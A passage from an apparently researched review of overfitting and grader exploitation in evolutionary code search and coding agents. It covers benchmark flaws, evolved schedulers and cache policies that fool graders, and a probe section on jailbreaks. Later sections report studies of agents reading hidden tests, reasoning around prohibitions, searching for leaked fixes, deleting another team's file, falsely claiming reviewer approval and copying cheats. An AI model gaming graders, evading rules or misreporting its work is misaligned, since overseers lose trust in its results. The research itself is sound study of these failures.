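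Comparisons between methods are more reliable than the rates themselves, because both methods face the same flawed tests, but the errors cancel only if the methods make similar mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' study, one agent led another by 7.2 percentage points on the official tests. Removing every patch that behaved differently from the developers' fix cut the lead to 2.2 points. Many of the removed patches may have been correct, but the drop shows how much a lead can depend on the grading. Ahmed and colleagues' net gain from refinement, five issues out of 449, is only 1.1 percentage points.

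Two versions of the same system probably make more similar mistakes than two different agents do, so some small gains may still be real. The risk that a gain comes from wrong patches is greater when the loop uses the developers' tests, because it can keep revising until a wrong patch passes them.

High scores on SWE-bench Verified are also hard to interpret. A model that solved every task except the 82 that OpenAI considered flawed would score 83.6%. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 scored 85.7% using tests it generated itself, so it must have passed some of the flawed tasks. It may have guessed or remembered the unstated details, and neither would be evidence that refinement produces more general patches.

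These problems don't affect the much larger net gain that Liang and colleagues measured, because their hidden tests came from outside SWE-bench and people had reviewed most of them. The evidence that refinement can help is therefore stronger for small functions than for repository issues.

### Benchmarks in use in late 2026

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has larger tasks in several programming languages. But SWE-bench Pro also takes its tests from pull requests. SWE-ABS found weak tests in a similar share of tasks in both benchmarks, even though agents scored much lower on SWE-bench Pro.

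OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks and withdrew its recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents working with a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. Most of the problems again involved strict tests or missing requirements. Low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from project histories.

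Researchers still use both benchmarks, but newer benchmarks rely less on tests written for a particular fix. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks written from scratch across 91 projects. Each task has a hand-written checker that tests what the program does rather than how its code is organised, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

Datacurve compared the two graders on 30 random tasks from each benchmark, using a language model to judge whether each patch worked. VentureBeat reports that SWE-bench Pro's grader accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's. Datacurve was testing its own product, and the judge could make mistakes, but OpenAI's audit also found that SWE-bench Pro often rejects correct patches.

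FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, includes maintainers' standards in its grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks, each of which took a project maintainer more than 40 hours to prepare. Hidden tests check the requested behaviour. On complex tasks, a language model can adapt these tests to the names a patch uses, so that a patch does not fail for naming a function differently. Other checks cover regressions, formatting and unnecessary changes. The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem. A language model also reviews code quality against the maintainer's criteria.

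A patch scores zero on FrontierCode if it fails any criterion that the maintainer considers essential, and some of these criteria don't concern behaviour. One task required a new function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a longer warning and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user would see the same message as with the approved version, but the patch failed because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. The overall score is therefore more relevant to METR's question about merging than to the rate of overfitting, which would include only failures of the behaviour and regression checks.

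## How evolved programs do on inputs the search never saw

Whether an evolved program has to work on new inputs depends on what the search is for. In circle packing, the goal is to find an arrangement of circles, so it doesn't matter if the program that found it would fail on a different number of circles.

A program for packing boxes has to work on future orders, so researchers need to score the finished program again on inputs the search did not use.

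### New inputs of the same kind

For programming contests, Pelleriti and colleagues let the search use public test cases, then re-scored the best programs on the private cases that the contest site, AtCoder, used for judging. They measured the difference between each final program and the seed in AtCoder rating points.

Pelleriti and colleagues scored 30 pairs of run and problem. On the private cases, the final program beat the seed in nine pairs and did worse in nine, even though its public score had risen. The other 12 showed no change. They write that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but by their own counts three did: EvoX (three of eight), OpenEvolve (three of nine) and ShinkaEvolve (two of six). GEPA overfitted on one of seven.

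| Problem | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| ahc015 | 0 | +2,194 |
| ahc024 | +1,606 | −1,610 |
| ahc026 | +1,735 | +10 |
| ahc027 | −69 | +30 |
| ahc046 | −1,995 | 0 |

*Change in private rating points from the seed to the final program, on five of the ten problems*

Six of the nine losses were small, at under 70 points. One was 489, and the two large ones in the table exceeded 1,600. A loss that large may mean the program crashed or ran out of time on some private cases, but Pelleriti and colleagues do not report the cause.

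They conclude that the problem predicts overfitting better than the framework does. The evidence is weak, because ahc027 is the only problem on which more than one framework overfitted. On ahc024, OpenEvolve's large gain and ShinkaEvolve's large loss suggest the particular run also matters a good deal.

Evolved rules for packing and scheduling held up better on fresh inputs in *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026). In the packing task, the program must put each item, of size 20 to 100, into a bin of capacity 150 before seeing the next. The search scored programs on 100 sequences of 120 items. Peng and colleagues call these sequences hidden because the model never saw them, but they correspond to visible tests because the search used the scores to choose which programs to keep. The held-out inputs were 100 fresh sequences and 20 from OR1, a standard collection with the same distribution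 of sizes.

AgenticEvolve lets the model run its own experiments between submissions, such as on sequences it generates. Peng and colleagues compared it with a version without experiments and with OpenEvolve, which could evaluate up to twice as many programs. They ran each method five times with each of three small 2026 models from DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen. The runs started from Best Fit, a rule that puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it.

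| Rule | Sequences used by the search | Fresh sequences | OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 6.55 | 6.39 | 5.81 |
| FunSearch's published rule | 6.10 | 6.21 | 5.30 |
| OpenEvolve | 5.80 | 5.94 | 5.19 |
| AgenticEvolve without experiments | 5.94 | 6.05 | 5.35 |
| AgenticEvolve | 3.86 | 4.14 | 3.39 |

*Bins used beyond a theoretical minimum, in per cent. The last three rows are averages over the three models.*

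AgenticEvolve's lead over Best Fit shrank by 0.44 percentage points, from 2.69 on the sequences used in the search to 2.25 on fresh ones. Overfitting may explain only part of this, because the lead of FunSearch's rule, which came from earlier work and had not been selected on the search sequences, also shrank by 0.27 points. The leads of OpenEvolve and of the version without experiments shrank by similar amounts, 0.30 and 0.27 points, so neither shows a clear sign of overfitting. AgenticEvolve's loss was a little larger than the change of sequences seems to explain, but it kept most of its lead.

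The scheduling results were similar. Each program chose which waiting job a machine should do next, and Peng and colleagues compared the average lateness of jobs with that under a published rule. With AgenticEvolve's programs, average lateness was 82% to 85% of the published rule's on the job streams used in the search, and 84% to 86% on new ones. With programs from the other two methods, it was 91% to 98% on the streams used in the search and 92% to 100% on new ones.

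The conditions favoured transfer, because the model knew the distribution of item sizes and the new job streams came from the same five combinations of workload and deadlines. A packing run cost between $1.08 and $4.48 on average with experiments, depending on the model, and between $0.34 and $0.56 without. Peng and colleagues did not test whether runs without experiments would do as well on the same budget.

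### When the score is partly luck

When each evaluation involves training a neural network, the score depends partly on the random seed, so the search can favour designs that got a lucky seed (the winner's curse).

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The probes had to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe, which computes a value for each token of the prompt and takes a weighted average of these values. It generated and evaluated about 2,500 designs.

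Kramár and colleagues believe that much of the first large drop in error during the search came from lucky starts. They reduced the noise by training each design several times per evaluation. By the measure used in the search, the evolved probe closed about half of the gap in test error between the seed and a perfect probe. In the final evaluation, it closed 28% of the gap, with an error of 2.53% against the seed's 3.53%.

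The difference between those figures could have causes other than noise. The search minimised the largest of several weighted error rates, while the final evaluation used a weighted average with different weights. Kramár and colleagues also retrained the evolved designs on a different mixture of data before the final test.

Kramár and colleagues measured how much a lucky random start helps by training each of their probe designs from 100 random starts. Choosing the start that did best on validation data, instead of a typical one, lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, though the median was only 0.3. AlphaEvolve's gain of a full percentage point over the seed was probably real, even though it is close to that average, because both probes in the final comparison had the benefit of 100 starts. When the researchers simulated repeats of this comparison from their recorded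 results, the evolved probe won more than 96% of the time. A probe they designed by hand had an error of 2.64%, about the same as the evolved one.

### New inputs of another kind

The average error hides large differences between kinds of prompt.

| Error | Seed | Evolved probe |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 87.9% | 4.8% |
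| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| False alarms on harmless long prompts | 0.0% | 1.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement in the table is on long prompts. Averaging over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can hide a short harmful request, so the evolved probe uses the most extreme values instead. AlphaEvolve found this design partly because Kramár and colleagues included attacks in long prompts when scoring the probes during the search, although they trained the probes only on short prompts.

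The score did not include jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past safeguards, and the evolved probe missed more than four times as many of them as the seed did. But the probe improved on attacks rewritten as stories, which the search did not use either. The share missed fell from 43.4% to 27.6%.

The original attention probe could also handle long prompts if it was trained on them. This lowered its overall error to 2.38%, slightly below the evolved probe's, but made training 22 times as expensive. The evolved design also had no advantage when the training and test data were alike. On public datasets where this was the case, and with a different language model, the evolved probes scored 0.930 and the attention probe 0.933, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

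An evolved program can lose its advantage when a single setting changes. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to save memory in language models. A model's key-value cache stores data about every token the model has read, and an eviction policy determines which entries to discard. One early policy, evolved to discard 12% of the cache, scored 85.5 out of 100 on RULER, a benchmark made up largely of tasks about finding information in long text. When it had to discard 25%, it fell about 20 points behind handwritten policies, and at 83% it fell about 40 points behind.

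At 12%, a policy can rank many entries badly and still keep the ones that matter, so accurate ranking gave a policy little advantage in the search. Poudel and colleagues moved the search to 83% and gave it different information about each token. The resulting policy combines three measures of how much attention a token and its neighbours receive.

This policy transferred well within RULER. To save time, the search had scored programs on samples of 2% and 5% of the benchmark. Poudel and colleagues ran the finished policy on all of RULER with two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, at two prompt lengths and without adjusting it for either model. It ranked first of six policies in all 12 settings that discarded at least 75% of the cache. When 88% was discarded, it led the next-best policy by 5.6 to 15.4 points.

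The evolved policy did much worse on questions about long documents. On InfiniteBench, another benchmark, Llama answered 40% of multiple-choice questions about books correctly with its full cache. With 75% of the cache discarded, it answered 34% correctly under the best rival policy and 2% under the evolved one. Poudel and colleagues treat the InfiniteBench results as exploratory, partly because their test software may have mishandled other tasks in the benchmark. But the evolved policy also trailed the same rival on LongBench-v2, scoring 18.7% against 26.4%. This is weaker evidence, because guessing would score 25% and the full cache scored only about 29%.

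This is probably because the policy gives most weight to tokens that the end of the prompt attends to. That suits a prompt that ends by asking for one fact, but a question about a whole book may depend on passages spread throughout it. Poudel and colleagues ran 500 more rounds of evolution on LongBench-v2, starting from the successful policy, but none of the new programs improved on it. They attribute this to a lack of suitable signals for the search to use.

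Held-out data can also miss the same cases as the data used in the search. In a second experiment, Peng and colleagues had several systems find equations that fitted scientific data. Three of the 12 problems concerned how a material responds to strain and temperature, but in all the data, including the test sets, temperature rose in exact proportion to strain. An equation could therefore attribute the effect of temperature to strain and still predict every test point correctly, and only data in which the two varied separately could expose the error. On one of these problems, three systems met the accuracy standard with an equation of the wrong form.

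### New structure and tuned constants

It is reasonable to expect a better method to work on new inputs and a finely tuned number to fail, since the number may be right only for the sample. The equation experiment partly supports this. Peng and colleagues tested each equation on data outside the range used to fit it. AgenticEvolve's equations met the accuracy standard on all 12 problems, and 11 had the correct form, apart from negligible extra terms in some. Without experiments, the system met the standard on eight problems and found the correct form on six. These figures come from one run per problem, so some of the difference may be due to luck.

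One problem involved a spring that slowly stiffens. The system without experiments wrote an equation that left out the stiffening and added two waves instead. On the out-of-range data, that equation's squared error was 1.8% of the variation in the data, while the equation with the correct form had almost no error.

However, an equation with the correct form still predicts poorly if its constants are wrong. Another equation described a population whose growth rate rises and falls in a regular cycle. With the correct form but the wrong frequency, the error was between 93% and 97% of the variation, hardly better than always predicting the average. AgenticEvolve tried many frequencies, fitted the other constants for each, and wrote the best frequency into the program as a fixed number. The resulting program was almost exact on the out-of-range data.

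The packing rules also contained tuned numbers that worked on new sequences. In one run, the model generated 400 sequences and found that 58% of Best Fit's wasted space was in bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item. It wrote a rule that estimates how much space a bin will eventually waste and tuned the estimate at 13 points. Before submitting the rule, the model had results showing an excess of 5.41% on the sequences used for tuning and 5.64% on new ones, so tuning had exaggerated the rule's quality only slightly. On the search's own sequences, the rule's excess was 5.39%, compared with 6.55% for Best Fit.

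The 13 numbers probably transferred because the model tuned them on 48,000 items from the same distribution that the search used. Tuning on less data, or in a narrower setting, is riskier. Across all the methods, four of the 90 final packing and scheduling programs tuned themselves within a time limit each time they started, so their results could change on a busier computer. When Peng and colleagues re-evaluated these four programs, only one score changed, and only slightly.

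The cache policy is harder to interpret because its structure did not come from the final evolutionary run. Poudel and colleagues had chosen its signals by reviewing earlier research, and the seed for that run already scored about 91.2 on RULER. Evolution changed the weights of the three signals from 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 to 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, which added about 0.2 points. The policy's success on new models and longer prompts is therefore mostly evidence about the seed. Four runs of 500 rounds that started from the older set of signals never found the new combination, although all three of its signals were available to the program.

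The contest runs could provide more direct evidence about whether tuning or restructuring is more likely to overfit, since Pelleriti and colleagues labelled every edit. But they did not report how programs with different kinds of edits compared on the private cases.

### Agents that change their own code

A coding agent is partly a program. Besides a language model, it has instructions, tools and code that controls the order of its work, and some agents can revise these based on their results on earlier tasks. For such an agent, a new input is a new task, such as a bug in a project it has never worked on.

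*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "self-evolving" only to agents that keep a change to themselves and do better on later work because of it. AlphaEvolve's search alone does not meet this definition, because it improves the program for a task and leaves the agent unchanged. An agent that fixes a bug after three attempts does not meet it either, unless it retains something that helps with later bugs.

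A change to an agent can overfit much as a patch can. Suppose an agent practises on bugs in Django and adds an instruction to look first at the code for web forms. Its success rate on those bugs might rise, but the instruction would waste time on bugs in a mathematics library. Or suppose it adds a step that catches a mistake its current language model often makes. A newer model that rarely makes that mistake would gain little from the step, and might do worse if the step used up part of its budget.

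Zhou and colleagues warn that researchers may use the same or closely related tasks to change an agent, decide whether to keep the change, and report the agent's final score. Adaptation to those tasks can then look like general progress. They recommend comparing the changed agent with a frozen copy of the original on held-out tasks under matched conditions, so that extra attempts or computation cannot explain any gain. They also want researchers to report which tasks the changed agent now fails and how much more it costs to run.

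An agent that rewrites a tool in the middle of a task can benefit at once, but it may be generalising from a single failure. If it waits until it has finished many tasks, it can check the change more broadly, but any benefit is delayed. A change to the code that controls an agent's work is harder to judge than a new note in its memory, because it can affect more of the agent's decisions. Zhou and colleagues found that most evaluations still measure success on individual tasks, which cannot show whether a retained change helped with later tasks.

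## Evolved and agent-written code that exploits the grader

An evolved program that does badly on new inputs has usually solved the inputs used to score it, but a program that exploits the grader may not have solved any. An evolutionary search can still select that program as a parent and generate dozens more from it.

### A scheduler that skipped the work

Transaction scheduling is one of the problems on which Oved and colleagues compared evolutionary frameworks, using GPT-5 mini. A program must put database transactions in an order that lets them finish as soon as possible. It receives three workloads of 100 transactions each, and its score depends on the makespan, the time its schedules take:

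score = 1,000,000 ÷ (1 + makespan)

The grader first checks that each schedule is valid. As Oved and colleagues explain, this check looks only at the transactions that the schedule contains. It catches a repeated transaction but not a missing one. A simplified version might look like this:

```python
def valid(schedule):
    return len(set(schedule)) == len(schedule)    # nothing appears twice
    # There is no check that all 100 transactions appear.
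```

Leaving out transactions shortens the makespan, so it raises the score.

| Framework | Transactions scheduled | Makespan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 of 300 | about 200 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 21,277 |

*The best program from 40 runs of each framework*

AdaEvolve's program scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 99. OpenEvolve's program dropped about 45 transactions from one workload but completed the other two workloads, which looks more like a bug than an exploit.

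### How one exploit fills a population

The model first has to write a program that skips work, but it doesn't have to do so often. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs produced the extreme version. If each run has a 5% chance of producing it, the chance that it appears at least once is 14% in a study with three runs and 87% in a study with 40. More rounds mattered less than more runs, since AdaEvolve's results on this problem stopped improving after about 40 of the 200 rounds.

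The new program then becomes a parent, because searches select for high scores. In an invented example, a population holds 40 programs, those that don't exploit the grader score about 4,000, and the search picks each parent with a probability proportional to its score.

| Copies of the exploit | Chance that the next parent is one of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 20 | 84% |

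A search that usually picks from its top scorers, as OpenEvolve does, would favour the exploit even more.

Most children of such a parent inherit the exploit, since an edit typically changes only part of a program. If a child went back to scheduling all the transactions, its score would fall from 21,277 to roughly 4,000, and the repair would count as a failure in the search.

Finally, copies of an exploit crowd out legitimate programs. In the worst run, Oved and colleagues found that the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all programs in the run had that exploit's score. They dropped three runs from their corrected results because exploits filled the entire top of the archive.

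The audit re-ran the leading programs and credited each remaining run with its best program that scheduled every transaction. This correction cut AdaEvolve's score from 5.06 to 1.02 times that of independent sampling at equal token cost. OpenEvolve's ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.02, and EvoX's stayed at 1.04.

The exploit had distorted average scores as well as records. AdaEvolve averaged 4,766 per run, ahead of EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. But if both exploiting runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

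When Oved and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs they checked scheduled every transaction, whereas 3 of the 120 winners with GPT-5 mini had skipped some. The choice of model may explain the difference, but so could luck. At GPT-5 mini's rate, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no such programs among 118.

### False prices and a cache that kept everything

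The Cloudcast grader had a different flaw, which was that it calculated the cost of each data-transfer plan from network data submitted by the program itself instead of from the real network. A plan could therefore deliver all the data and still be scored at a fraction of its true cost. Rerunning the program gave the same false cost, so Oved and colleagues had to compare the submitted network with the real one to detect this. EvoX's best program had exploited the flaw, and removing it cut EvoX's lead over independent sampling from 8% to 5%.

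They also checked the graders for the other problems.

| Problem | What the grader accepted | Runs whose best program had this fault |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Missing transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | A false price | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | A plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | A scheduler that served 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
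| Heilbronn | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

The PRISM programs did not affect the published comparison, because the logs recorded how many requests each program served and the researchers had excluded the invalid programs. Without that filter, an invalid program would have been the overall winner under all three frameworks. Invalid winners were rare on the other problems, but a single one is enough to invalidate the result of a search that reports only its best program. The graders for the two mathematical problems check the circles or points directly, which leaves less room for this kind of exploit.

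Poudel and colleagues found a simpler exploit while evolving policies for discarding parts of a language model's key-value cache. Two of their runs produced programs that scored 95.6 on the RULER benchmark while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache. These scores were suspiciously close to the 95.7 the model achieved with its full cache, and both programs turned out to have kept the entire cache.

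The cause was the loss of five characters from the line that selects which entries to keep:

```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]    # the k highest-scoring entries
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)         # all the entries, in a new order
```

The grader did not count the entries that a program kept. When Poudel and colleagues restored the missing characters, one program scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, a difference that the exploit had hidden. The policy they eventually published scored 84.6. Once a program keeps the whole cache, its formula for ranking entries no longer affects its score, so later edits can damage the formula without penalty. That may be how the weaker program's formula became so poor.

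In a longer run of 1,500 rounds, the same fault let an exploit replace a good program. By round 1,073, the search had found a policy that used the same three signals as the published one and scored within about half a point of it. By round 1,264, a program that kept the whole cache had replaced that policy as the best. The two programs came from separate lineages, so an exploit can replace a good program without descending from it.

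Users of AlphaEvolve describe similar experiences. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with it over three months. One user reported that the system had created a new type of list with its own definition of length. This resembles the invented leap-year patch that returned an object equal to everything. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the grader, but here the program redefined the length of the list it gave the grader.

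Another user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The study describes such exploits as frequent but does not count them. They occurred even though an AI assistant had reviewed each experiment for known loopholes. Users usually found the exploits that this review missed by watching a run, then corrected the grader and started again.

### Exploits without intent

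These exploits require only that some edits raise the score by accident and that the search keeps whatever scores highest. They can occur without a model that intends to cheat, and even GenProg's random edits sometimes exploited a grader.

The missing `[-k:]` is a mistake a programmer might make by accident. In the 1,500-round run, the model also had no clear warning not to edit the line. The line was outside the markers that show which code may change, but OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention the markers, and the software applied edits outside them.

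The list with a new definition of length is harder to explain as a mistake. The model may have worked out what the grader would measure and written code to satisfy it. The user's account doesn't show whether it did, but selection would favour the program either way.

Whether an exploit is deliberate or accidental matters when choosing a remedy. An instruction not to exploit the grader might stop a deliberate trick, but a model that has dropped five characters by accident has no reason to apply it.

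### Coding agents that may recognise the shortcut

A coding agent can read files, run commands and reason at length about its task, so it has more opportunity to notice a shortcut and recognise it as one. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, reports that agents reason explicitly about fooling the grader, sometimes while referring to instructions that forbid it.

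Shortcuts are common in the tasks used to test such agents. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three models looked for ways to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without solving them. They succeeded on 409 tasks (22%) without seeing the graders' code. The prompt told them to look for shortcuts, so the result measures how many tasks can be exploited and is only weak evidence of how often an agent would exploit them unprompted.

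Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured what agents do when a shortcut is available. They gave each of 89 command-line tasks a folder containing the reference solution and the grading tests, and installed a monitor that recorded any access to those files. Five agents tried every task under five sets of instructions.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using leaked information | Avoid solution and test files | Avoid this folder |
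|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

*Share of runs in which the agent accessed the solution or tests*

For four of the models, a general warning roughly halved the rate, and a specific one nearly eliminated the behaviour. Gemini's rate rose slightly after the general warning, but chance could explain the increase. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic case, because a developer who knew about a particular leak could remove it.

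The rates without a warning are hard to interpret as cheating. The paper says a note in the folder told agents not to explore it, but the note, as printed in the paper, only explains what the files are for. An agent could reasonably have treated the files as reference material. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read the tests, and offered to redo the work without them.

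Other runs look more like evasion. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, but it ran programs from the folder and then reasoned that the rule prohibited only reading. Gemini considered whether copying the reference solution was an exploit and decided that it was legitimate problem-solving.

The monitor could detect only one kind of exploit, so Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound. But an agent that searched every file for a particular word would probably also have triggered the monitor, perhaps without noticing what it had opened.

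How often a model cheats depends heavily on the benchmark. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models, all except Gemini, on two other benchmarks. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by violating the description. The four models did this on 78% to 100% of tasks. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues let agents view and edit the visible tests, but the four models cheated at most 2% of the time. GLM-5.2 had the highest cheating rate of the four on Roth and colleagues' own benchmark but the lowest on ImpossibleBench.

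Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, covers newer models and more kinds of shortcut. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. It was 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

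Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than exploiting a grader. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This is harmful, but it need not involve a flaw in a test or a score, so Gray Swan's percentages are not directly comparable with those from Roth and colleagues.

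### Looking for the answer

Unlike Roth and colleagues, who placed the answers where agents could find them, Gui (2026) removed the answers in *Coding or Cheating* and recorded whether agents still looked for them. Eight models, plus Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, worked on 20 tasks from three large software projects, with three runs per task. The agents could read the code but not change it, and they had no internet access.

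Nearly all the models tried to find the developers' fix instead of working it out. Some looked for later versions of the project, and some went on to search the rest of the machine. Gui observed such attempts on 18 of the 20 tasks, and more models tended to try this on harder tasks. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which was flagged only on one task about a build failure, where Gui considers inspecting the installed software a normal part of the job.

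It isn't always clear that these searches were cheating. A programmer fixing a bug in a public project might sensibly check whether somebody has already fixed it, and listing the software installed on a machine is routine. The evidence of cheating is stronger when an agent's reasoning shows that it thought it was being tested. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash concluded that it was probably working on a benchmark, suspected that the fix might still be stored somewhere, and searched for it.

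Gui argues that models learned this behaviour during reinforcement learning on tasks that leaked their answers. That would explain why they kept looking when there was nothing to find, but the study did not compare models with different training.

Gui reports that agents typically tried an honest approach first and searched for the fix once they were stuck. But in Roth and colleagues' runs with the general warning, half of the first accesses to the folder came in the first quarter of the run. This is probably because these agents could come across the folder while looking around, whereas Gui's had to search for the fix. Both studies found more of this behaviour on harder tasks, where a search over patches is also likely to make the most attempts.

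Severe cases seem to be less common in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that coding agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. Some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. The 2% figure includes only severe cases, and many everyday tasks are probably easier than the benchmarks and have no grader to exploit.

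### Many attempts and shared work

The rates from Gray Swan, Roth and colleagues, and Gui describe agents working alone. None of these experiments kept the highest-scoring results and had a model build on them, so the rates do not measure how often an exploit would win an evolutionary search.

Even if an agent rarely exploits the grader, the rate can matter in a large search. If every attempt had an independent 0.8% chance of exploiting the grader, 100 attempts would have a 55% chance of producing at least one exploit, and 500 attempts would have a 98% chance. But an average rate can hide large differences between tasks. A model that cheated in 20% of runs on one task and never on the other 24 would also average 0.8%. A search would then find an exploit quickly on that task and perhaps never on the others.

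There is little direct evidence on whether longer searches or stronger selection produce more exploits. Oved and colleagues varied the numbers of runs and rounds, but their result for transaction scheduling depends on a handful of runs. The 1,500-round cache experiment was a single run. Neither study tested whether favouring high scores more strongly led to more exploits.

The closest experiment on how exploits spread between agents is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). It used six models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

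Vaid also changed only the label on the cheat, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to varying selection. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but most also copied one labelled as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A low score might therefore not stop an exploit from spreading in an evolutionary search if the program containing it still appears in later prompts.

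The effect carried over to new problems with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if their earlier record had also been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Exploits could therefore spread through an evolving population both because selection picks them as parents and because models imitate what they see in the prompt. Vaid's agents did not evolve programs over many generations, so the experiments do not show how much imitation would add to selection.

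## Methods for getting patches that generalise

Some remedies for overfitting and grader exploits improve the tests, others change how the search selects or edits patches, and the rest protect the grader.

### Better tests

If no test checks the requested behaviour, a model can write one, but a wrong test can do more harm than having no test. *MineValiCoder* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a function that should square a number. One generated test gives the square of 4 as 6. A model revising the function to pass that test can end up writing `return x + 2`, which is right for 2 but wrong for almost every other number.

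Their system checks each generated test by hiding the expected output and having the model work it out again from the problem description. It keeps the test only if the two answers match. This raised the share of valid tests from 80.7% to 93.3% on HumanEval, and from 72.9% to 84.1% on APPS, a harder benchmark. With GPT-4, a 2023 model, writing the code, the system solved 96.3% of HumanEval problems in full form and 90.9% without the module that contains this check. These scores come from the benchmark's own tests, which the loop had not used.

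The check requires one more answer per test and mostly removes slips, but it can't remove errors the model makes consistently. For example, a model that treats no century year as a leap year will give February 2000 28 days both times.

MineValiCoder also accepts a revision only if it fixes a failing test without breaking any test that already passed. This preserves earlier progress, but it can also keep a wrong program in place because that program passes a wrong test. Suppose the current program is `x + 2`, which passes the faulty test for 4 and fails a correct test for 3. Changing it to `x * x` would pass the correct test but fail the faulty one, so the system would reject the right answer.

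CoCoEvo improves the tests during the search. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *CoCoEvo*, and some of them later built Agent-CoEvo, which applies the idea to whole repositories. CoCoEvo starts from a written description of one function:

1. The model writes ten programs and a first set of tests.
2. The system runs every program on every test.
3. The model writes ten new programs, either by combining two earlier ones or by rewriting one with a different method. The ten fittest programs survive.
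4. The model sees the current tests and the best program, with any lines that no test has run marked, and writes more tests.
5. The system scores the tests, discards the weaker ones and returns to step 3.

The fitness of a program rewards agreement, as in Agent-CoEvo, but gives it less weight:

fitness of a program = √(number of programs that pass exactly the same tests) × number of tests it passes

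Suppose several wrong programs share a mistake and pass the same five tests, while a single correct program passes nine. Without the square root, two wrong programs outrank the correct one, since 2 × 5 = 10 and the correct program scores 9. With the square root, it takes four, since √4 × 5 = 10. This makes a shared mistake less likely to win, but six wrong programs out of ten would still win.

Each test has two scores. Confidence is the total fitness of the programs that pass the test, divided by the number of programs. Discrimination measures how well the test separates the programs:

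discrimination = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

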